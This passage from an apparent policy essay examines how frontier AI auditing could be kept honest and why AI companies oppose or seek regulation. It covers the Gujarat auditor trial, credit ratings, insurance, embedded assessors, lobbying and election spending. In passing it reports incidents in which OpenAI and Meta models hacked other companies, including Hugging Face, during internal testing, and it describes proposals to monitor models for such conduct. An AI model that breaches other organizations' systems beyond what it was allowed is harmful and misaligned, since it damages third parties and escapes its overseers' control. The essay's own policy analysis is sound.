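Hadfield answers that a lenient auditor could lose its license. Suppose Quill's license is worth $30 million in future profits, and going easy on clients would win it an extra $3 million this year. Leniency is then profitable on average unless it carries more than a 10% chance of losing the license. The strength of the objection depends on that probability. If officials often discover lenient audits, competition does little harm and may produce the better tests that Hadfield hopes for, but the license gives no protection if they discover leniency only after a disaster.

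Reputation might also keep auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But Andersen approved those books for years before anyone punished it, and by then investors had lost their money.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested the objection. In Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

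They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, leaving the others under the old rules. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same chimneys again.
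- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also measured factories under the old rules, where auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, fine matter such as soot and dust. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories the researchers had assigned to them. Since these auditors had the same skill and character under both systems, the difference came mainly from the incentives.

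Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. This makes sense if the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violators, because the dirtiest factories then had the most to fear from an accurate report.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors can slant their reports when clients choose and pay them, but weaker evidence about which remedy to copy. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the factory, and repeat measurements made lying risky. Because the trial introduced all three together, its results don't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only random assignment and central payment might get less than the full effect.

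AI auditors also have a harder job, because honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. In Gujarat, checkers could recognize a false report by measuring a chimney's emissions again, since honest engineers with the same instrument will get similar readings. A lenient AI auditor could describe its choices as professional judgment, and a repeat check might not prove otherwise.

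### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies are a second test, and their work involves more judgment. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the company that sells a bond has usually paid for its rating, and it can hire a different agency instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

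Conflicts of interest were only part of the cause. The agencies' statistical models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency with no conflicts might have made the same mistake. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn looked at competition more directly, studying corporate bonds during a period when a third agency, Fitch, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

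That finding is awkward for Hadfield, whose plan depends on competition to improve quality. The rating agencies even had a kind of official approval, since the SEC recognized them and many financial rules relied on their grades. But the government didn't require them to achieve a set outcome, such as a maximum default rate for each grade, as Hadfield's licenses would. Such a rule might have worked for bonds because default rates are measurable. It would be harder to apply to AI catastrophes, for the reason Quill's record illustrates.

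### Ways to make auditors stricter

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is to have someone other than the developer assign the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and match auditors to audits. The fees would be voluntary, which is a serious weakness, because a developer that dislikes its auditor could leave. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, and a state could collect mandatory audit fees the same way.

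Assigning auditors to developers would weaken Hadfield's plan, however, because an auditor gains nothing by inventing a faster or cheaper test if developers can't choose who audits them. The clearinghouse could restore some of the incentive to improve tests by giving more work to auditors whose findings hold up when someone repeats them. Auditors would then compete on accuracy for the clearinghouse's business.

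This approach also faces resistance. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study a system that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system.

Repeat checks are easier to add to existing laws because developers can still choose their auditors. With the figures above, Quill stays honest if leniency carries more than a 10% risk of losing its license. If a regulator repeated one audit in four and detected leniency half the time, the risk would be 12.5%. CAISI could not repeat the audits itself on its present budget, but it could commission a rival auditor to do so.

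Lawmakers could instead make auditors liable to people whom a negligent audit harms. An auditor would then think harder before approving a weak safeguard. But most AI evaluators are small, and a firm with $20 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster. Liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt a firm doesn't deter it further. Liability can also arrive late. In 2015, seven years after the financial crisis, Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion over its mortgage ratings.

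AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay claims, while an auditor that does so may lose a client or its reputation. Suppose an insurer covers Tarn for $1 billion and charges $5 million a year, based on a 0.5% yearly chance of paying the full amount. If the real chance is 2%, the insurer loses an average of $15 million a year. It therefore has good reason to inspect Tarn closely and charge less for better safeguards, even though Tarn chose and pays it. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer already works somewhat like this, tying premiums to INPO's inspection grades.

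Insurance has trouble with rare disasters too. An insurer could undercharge Tarn for ten years and still report a profit every year, and the executives who set the price might have left before the claim arrived. Policies also have limits, so the insurer would have no money at stake in damage above $1 billion. Ball describes the opposite problem in the 1980s, when American liability law became so unpredictable that some vaccine makers, day-care centers and towns couldn't afford insurance or get it at all. Under those conditions, a law requiring insurance might amount to a ban, with insurers deciding who may build frontier models.

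Compulsory insurance also works poorly with Ball's safe harbor. An insurer has a financial reason to care about Tarn's safeguards because Tarn might have to pay victims of misuse. If a certificate blocks those victims' lawsuits, that reason disappears. A legislature that wants insurers to help prevent misuse has to leave developers liable for it.

For existing laws, repeat checks and a pooled fee together look like the best first step. They address the weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed, and they don't require anyone to put a price on a catastrophe that has never happened.

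### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have started to give outside evaluators access without waiting for these laws. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

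OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it agreed on with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access addresses the information gap better than any external test. An assessor working inside the company can read internal messages, ask an engineer why a test was cut short, and compare what the developer publishes with what its staff believe. The right to publish without a veto is also valuable, because a developer that blocked a damaging report would have to break a public promise.

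The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though, because examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. METR and the others need an AI company's invitation, so they may soften a report to keep their access, much as an auditor may soften one to keep a paying client. Delays also matter, since a finding that appears after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

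Even an independent investigator may need the company it is investigating to help pay for the work. When METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models affected Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and a nonprofit might struggle to pay such a bill itself. A pooled fund could pay for computing as well as salaries.

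Redactions are hard to avoid, because a report on how a model could help build a weapon might itself be dangerous. Under one of the new state laws, a California IVO that redacts an annual report must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Applying the same rule to assessors' reports would let readers see how much a developer had asked the assessors to leave out.

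### What an audit can establish

Even an honest auditor with full access can answer some questions much better than others. It can check records. If Tarn promised ten days of outside testing and allowed six, an auditor with the calendar and contracts will find out. Most of the work Illinois requires is like this, and accountants and lawyers have long done similar work.

Testing the model itself is less reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a test that finds nothing may mean only that the testers weren't clever or patient enough.

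Statistics also limit what a clean result can prove. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be one in 1,000, so if users made a million similar attempts, about 1,000 could succeed. Even that calculation assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real criminals, who may try methods no tester has thought of.

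An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and so proposes certifying companies, including their research practices and security, instead of individual models. This seems right for a yearly audit, but individual models would still need testing before each important release and after large changes.

Auditors should therefore make narrow claims. An auditor can verify that Tarn ran the tests in its framework on the version it released and that the testers had ten days, but not that Tarn's model is safe. A certificate that didn't distinguish between these claims could be worse for the public than no certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

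The legal weight of an audit should depend on how much it can prove. California's rule, under which a court considers the audit along with other evidence, suits the current state of the science. Under a full safe harbor, a certificate would settle a question that the auditor had no reliable way to answer.

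## Why large AI companies oppose regulation, and when they ask for it

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, then asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. That summer the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each called for regulation of frontier AI, while the head of Meta warned against anything that would delay American releases. A company's position depends largely on what it would lose under a particular rule and whether its rivals would have to follow the rule too. A general dislike of rules can't explain the disagreement, since all four companies train large models.

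### What a company stands to lose

Regulation may hurt AI developers most by delaying them, because none stays ahead for long. Mark Zuckerberg argued in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026) that developers copy one another's innovations within months, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A one-month government review would use up half of that lead unless rivals had to wait as well.

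A company that mainly fears delay should accept scrutiny that doesn't postpone its releases, as Meta does. Zuckerberg proposed that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training and provide engineers to help officials secure critical systems. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, accepts mandatory testing by CAISI, but would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

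Compliance also takes money and computing power. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that many compliance costs are fixed, so large companies can bear them more easily. A $20 million program would take 4% of the revenue of a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Meta is one of the richest companies and among the most resistant to regulation, which suggests that cost is not the main objection.

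Companies may also fear losing trade secrets or the final say over a release. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that the company cares more about the final say. It accepts published frameworks and annual audits as long as it can redact sensitive details, but it wants CAISI to recommend safeguards without the power to block a model. Zuckerberg wrote that he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, then gave Meta's own board the power to approve release criteria. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

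A catastrophe could also bring lawsuits far larger than any fine in the state laws. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that limited suits over catastrophic harm. It would have protected developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain harms, including severe emotional distress to a child (Fortune, 2026). That summer Illinois enacted the audit law SB 315 instead of either bill. OpenAI's June blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", but the company could still support a bill like SB 3444 without contradicting itself, because that bill's protection had conditions.

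Fear of foreign rivals is the hardest of these incentives to test, because every side appeals to it. In OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025) wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from laws that burdened their competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry hampered by regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes this kind of argument for treating leniency as "the only patriotic option".

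Amodei fears a foreign lead at least as much. He compares a country just three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Yet he favors strict rules at home, and would protect the American lead by denying advanced chips to China. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes rules that could apply to every frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it comes from. This partly answers Lehane, because Chinese developers would face the same tests when selling to Americans, though not when selling to anyone else or supplying their own army.

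### Objections that may be right

Some arguments against regulation would be reasonable even from someone with no money at stake. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He warns, from experience with the company's own safety policy, that a fixed list of requirements can lead companies to put 95% of their compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A legislature may take years to correct such mistakes in a statute, while a company can rewrite its own policy in weeks. This is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

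This is an argument for waiting until the risks are clearer. Amodei now thinks they are clear enough, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who still calls standards premature should be able to say what evidence would justify them, because otherwise the argument could justify waiting forever.

Companies also complain that each state may write different rules. To avoid this, Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have been generous to developers, who could have met their duties under state law by signing one of CAISI's much weaker voluntary agreements.

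The state laws have also turned out to be more alike than the companies feared. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that the laws in California, New York and Illinois "share common requirements", and a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's too. The developer still has to deal with officials in three states, and later amendments could make the laws diverge.

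Another common concern is that regulation will hurt start-ups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 53 put them at a disadvantage, although the law's main duties apply only to large developers. The complaint is more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers can't recall these models or monitor how people use them, so a law that required either would effectively ban them, and start-ups would lose the free models they build products on.

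Nvidia, Microsoft and others made this case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find flaws that one company would miss. They also admitted that no one can easily trace or reverse changes to a released model, which is a reason to test open models before release.

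### A race between two companies

The example of two invented developers, Tarn and Brack, shows why a company might fight one safety rule and welcome another that demands the same thing. Each is about to release a model and can either run a month of safety tests or skip them. If they release together, each earns 10. Testing costs a company 2. If only one skips, it gets to market first and takes 4 of the other's earnings. Skipping also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, so each company that skips costs the two companies an average of 3 each.

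| | Brack tests | Brack skips |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn tests | Tarn 8, Brack 8 | Tarn 1, Brack 11 |
| Tarn skips | Tarn 11, Brack 1 | Tarn 4, Brack 4 |

Tarn earns 3 more by skipping whatever Brack does (11 instead of 8 if Brack tests, 4 instead of 1 if Brack skips), and the same is true for Brack. So both skip and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

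If a rule forces only Tarn to test, Brack still skips the tests and Tarn's earnings fall from 4 to 1, so Tarn will oppose the rule even if it thinks the tests are a good idea. Brack's earnings rise from 4 to 11, so it might well lobby for the rule. The export controls on Fable put Anthropic in roughly Tarn's position. If the rule binds both companies, each company's earnings rise from 4 to 8 and both should support it, provided that the average penalty for skipping is more than 3.

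Tarn and Brack might manage without a rule if they met often enough to punish each other for skipping, as in Scholz's repeated game. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development may be closer to a game played once, which gives developers less reason to cooperate.

The result also depends on how much an accident would hurt the companies themselves. Let *L* be the average loss that a company causes to each of the two companies by skipping testing, which was 3 above. Each company earns 10 − 2*L* if both skip and 8 if both test, so both prefer a common rule when *L* is more than 1. Without a rule, each still does better by skipping as long as *L* is less than 6. For any value between 1 and 6, they therefore want the rule but won't test without it. If *L* is below 1, neither wants the rule, however much an accident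 would hurt everyone else.

A foreign competitor can again change whether the companies want the rule. With *L* at 3, the common rule is worth 4 to each company. If a foreign developer that doesn't have to test would take more than 4 from each of them during the month's delay, both would rather have no rule. Zuckerberg makes this argument. Whether it is correct depends on how many customers would switch in a month, which he doesn't estimate.

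### Rules that hurt rivals more

The race explains why companies might want a rule that makes them all safer, but they may also have more self-serving reasons to want regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his words to AI. The reasoning is that people get involved when they have enough at stake. If a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and most of the consumers will never hear of it.

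Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule must burden its rivals more, so that they raise their prices or sell less, which lets the company raise its own price. Suppose a certification rule costs $100 million a year each for Tarn, which has $10 billion in revenue, and a competitor with $400 million. That is 1% of Tarn's revenue but 25% of the competitor's, and the competitor leaves the market. If Tarn can then charge 2% more without losing customers, it gains $200 million a year, or $100 million after paying for certification.

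Such a company needs respectable allies. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, called the usual alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because they sold more when the stores were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public. In AI, the Baptists could be safety campaigners, and the bootleggers could be leading developers or firms that sell audits. On the other side, the open-weights letter similarly unites believers in open software with companies that sell chips and cloud computing to the people who run open models. In both cases the moral argument could still be right.

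The evidence that AI companies are seeking this kind of advantage is mixed. Ball observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* describes how Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that supply them. Such rules would shift the cost of regulation onto the suppliers' customers without excluding rival developers.

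The leading companies have mostly asked for high thresholds, whereas a developer that wanted to drive out start-ups would ask for low ones. Lehane wanted California to exempt small developers, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. But these exemptions don't help a company about to catch up, which would have to pay for certification just as it became a serious competitor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the leaders already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

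Companies can also ask for a mild rule to prevent a harsh one. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, a 2024 interview study, found that some companies do more than the law requires to convince regulators that self-regulation is enough and to have a say when new rules are written.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI published its federal blueprint on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order on frontier AI. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois had tried out similar laws, and Congress would make their common requirements national. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. Those above a set capability level would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organizations CAISI had certified. Congress would then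 preempt state laws on the same risks.

CAISI would become a permanent agency with more money and staff. Once it had enough expertise, it would test the most capable models before release, and developers would have to publish its findings and say how they had responded. This is considerably more than Lehane offered California a year earlier. But the deadline could undo much of this oversight, because CAISI might often miss it on its present budget. OpenAI asks Congress to fund the agency properly, but Congress could enact the deadline without providing the money.

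Preemption is the bigger concession OpenAI wants in return. Unlike ARI's plan, OpenAI's would not let states keep stricter rules, so only Congress could close a gap in the federal law.

One such gap appeared within two months. The blueprint's reporting duty would cover only incidents involving deployed models, and the two models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. The incident also fell outside California's disclosure rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that on August 21 OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

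The simplest explanation is that OpenAI learned from a frightening failure. The timing of its request fits this explanation, and the request addresses exactly what went wrong. In the two-company example, an incident like this raises *L*, which may lead a company that opposed a common rule to want one.

Commercial motives could also explain the request. OpenAI was already paying for the new safeguards, so a law would cost it little extra and would make its rivals pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a "moat" against smaller companies, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. His company could gain customers among developers that need such controls. For now, the moat is a weaker explanation than raising rivals' costs, because OpenAI asked to change which stages of development SB 53 covers, not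 which companies. The main burden would fall on other large developers, as we would expect from the race between Tarn and Brack.

Meta's case shows that an incident alone doesn't make a company support regulation. One of Meta's models also hacked another company, and Zuckerberg's essay followed days later (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg may think that another accident would damage Meta less than OpenAI expects one would damage OpenAI, or that a month's delay would damage Meta more.

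OpenAI continued in the same direction in September, when it backed four California bills and called for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One of the bills is on independent safety assessments and another is on standards for auditors.

### Three plans in five weeks

By mid-July the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan within about five weeks. Axios found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and wanted the United States to lead. They disagreed about who should have the last word:

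| | Existing body they would copy | How it could restrict a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the brokers' regulator | Reviews would start as voluntary; passing could later become a condition of sale |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum could withhold access to models and markets |

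Altman's plan is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own blueprint, which would give CAISI no power to block a model. An international body may seem less threatening because governments would take years to set it up.

All three men run companies in the same race, and Hassabis wrote that its pace was leaving too little time to make the technology safe. His standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Neither Tarn nor Brack could safely slow down alone, so such a body would be useful to both.

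After the government improvised restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, companies also had reason to expect sudden bans if there was no formal rule. Suppose *L* is only 0.5, so that Tarn and Brack each earn 9 without a rule and 8 with one. They would normally oppose the rule. But if each expects sudden bans to cost it 2 on average, and expects the rule to end them, it will expect to earn only 7 without the rule, and both will ask for one. Amodei's plan includes protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which a company in Anthropic's position would want.

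### Companies that earn money in different ways

The industry divides differently over the open-weights letter. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it is better off with many developers than with rules that leave only a few. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, then signed by 25 companies, in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nvidia could lose customers around the world if open models were banned, whereas a safety test that delayed one developer would hardly affect it.

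Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organized the letter and thinks the signatories wanted to prevent restrictions like the ones on Fable. Microsoft builds its own models and rents out computing power for other companies' models, so it has reason to want both a wide choice of models and tolerable rules for the largest ones. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed Hassabis's plan, saying the goal was "a frontier ecosystem that promotes innovation and choice" (The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*).

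Google also signed the letter, while the head of its AI laboratory was proposing compulsory tests for both open and closed frontier models. The two positions are compatible if few open models reach the frontier. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic is not among the signatories. Its absence is consistent with its preference for tighter control, and also with its commercial interest, since free models compete with the ones it sells.

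Meta has the most varied reasons to resist regulation. Zuckerberg plans to give billions of people personal AI agents, many of them free, and long reviews would slow the rollout. He plans to start releasing open models again, and limits on them would damage that plan. He also objects to restrictions on distillation (training one model on another's answers), which is most useful to companies trying to catch up.

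Investors' interests also differ. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator signed the letter. A firm with stakes in hundreds of small companies benefits from cheap models and low barriers to entry, while an investor whose money is mostly in one leading developer might be happy with high barriers.

### What a public statement can reveal

A company's call for regulation is weak evidence of its motives because companies with different motives would make the same call. Suppose a company sincerely worried about catastrophe has a 90% chance of calling for regulation, and a company that only wants an advantage has an 80% chance. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should be only about 53% confident that the company is sincere after hearing the call (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

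A company gives up even less by calling for regulation when the law is unlikely to pass, because it can get credit for requesting a law it never expects to obey. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight, while Trump led the opposition to it and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

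A request is more informative when it is specific and could hurt the company making it. If the worried company has a 60% chance of asking for an agency that could block its own products, and the opportunist only 15%, the same listener should go from 50% to 80% confident that a company making this request is worried. By this measure, Amodei's proposal is better evidence of concern than OpenAI's, which keeps the release decision with the developer. It isn't proof, because Anthropic had already had a model blocked without a clear standard, and it may expect to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

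A selfish motive doesn't make a proposal bad. In the two-company example, Tarn and Brack support the common rule entirely for their own profit, and the public still gets safer models. Legislators can judge the thresholds, the deadlines and the power to block a release without knowing what Altman or Zuckerberg privately believes. The amendments a company's lobbyists request once a bill is advancing are usually a better guide to what the company wants than an essay by its chief executive.

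## How industry opposition changes the rules

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the state fine a developer up to $10 million per violation. After months of objections from technology trade groups, the final law set the maximum at $1 million. Many critics would call this regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. But legislators might also cut a penalty because someone correctly showed them that it was too high.

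### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture strictly. Regulation has to move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, it has to do so consistently or repeatedly, and the industry has to have intended the change and acted to get it. Anyone alleging capture should therefore show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the claim wrong.
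2. A shift in policy away from that and toward the industry's interest.
3. Deliberate pressure from the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose a bill would require Tarn, the invented developer, to report incidents within 24 hours. Tarn asks for 72 hours and offers evidence that its engineers need that long to find out what went wrong. If that is true, and earlier reports would have been useless, a legislature that agrees has relied on industry expertise and the public loses nothing. If the legislature refuses, Tarn has only lobbied. If Tarn gets 60 days although its own engineers think three are enough, the change looks like capture, especially if the same thing happens to the next bill.

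Showing that an industry benefits from a rule doesn't prove that it captured the regulator. Almost any regulation moves money around, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in an 1892 letter advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney expected the commission that enforced it to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer predicted they would.

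Capture also comes in degrees. If industry pressure cuts a rule's net benefit to the public from $100 million a year to $40 million, the capture is weak and the rule is still worth having. If the rule ends up doing the public more harm than good, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off repealing or replacing it. People who allege capture often immediately call for deregulation, which makes sense only when the capture is strong.

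Unions and activists, like companies, can shape rules in their favor, and Ball opposes a central AI regulator partly because so many groups might try. But *Law Proofing the Future* gives reasons to worry most about companies in a field like AI, where the technology changes quickly, regulators know less than developers, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

### Lobbying and election money

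OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual amounts. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other big technology company.

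These totals are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules because they cover everything a company lobbies about, such as data centers, and include spending by Anthropic, which wants stricter federal rules than most of its rivals do. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

Election money divides more clearly into two sides. Both work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried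 to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money does not go to elections, and that Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. That is less than half of what the industry's donors gave. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals at more than $180 million, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. These were some of the most closely watched races:

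| Race | Leading the Future and linked groups | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District (Democratic primary) | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
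| Colorado's 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither network could reliably decide a close race. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost even though his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result therefore wasn't a clear win for light regulation. In November most Republicans backed by either network lost, but many of them might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements, because Democrats won control of Congress that night. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits some of the Democratic victories to anger over data centers.

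A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, so its overall rate means little. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The money could also scare legislators. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, though no one can count how often this happens. But a threat loses force when the group behind it keeps losing. White (2026) makes this point about the cryptocurrency industry's similar strategy in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

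### The campaign to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. It promised to support candidates who favor a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

The campaign has mostly failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt failed at the end of that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states could go on enforcing theirs unless a court ruled against them.

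None of the three main federal bills of late 2026 would override stronger state laws, which is further evidence that industry's spending doesn't always get it what it wants. But the bills' sponsors already wanted regulation, so the bills are a biased sample of congressional opinion. The FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws when it had a Republican co-author, so preemption might return in a bill that needs Republican votes or Trump's signature.

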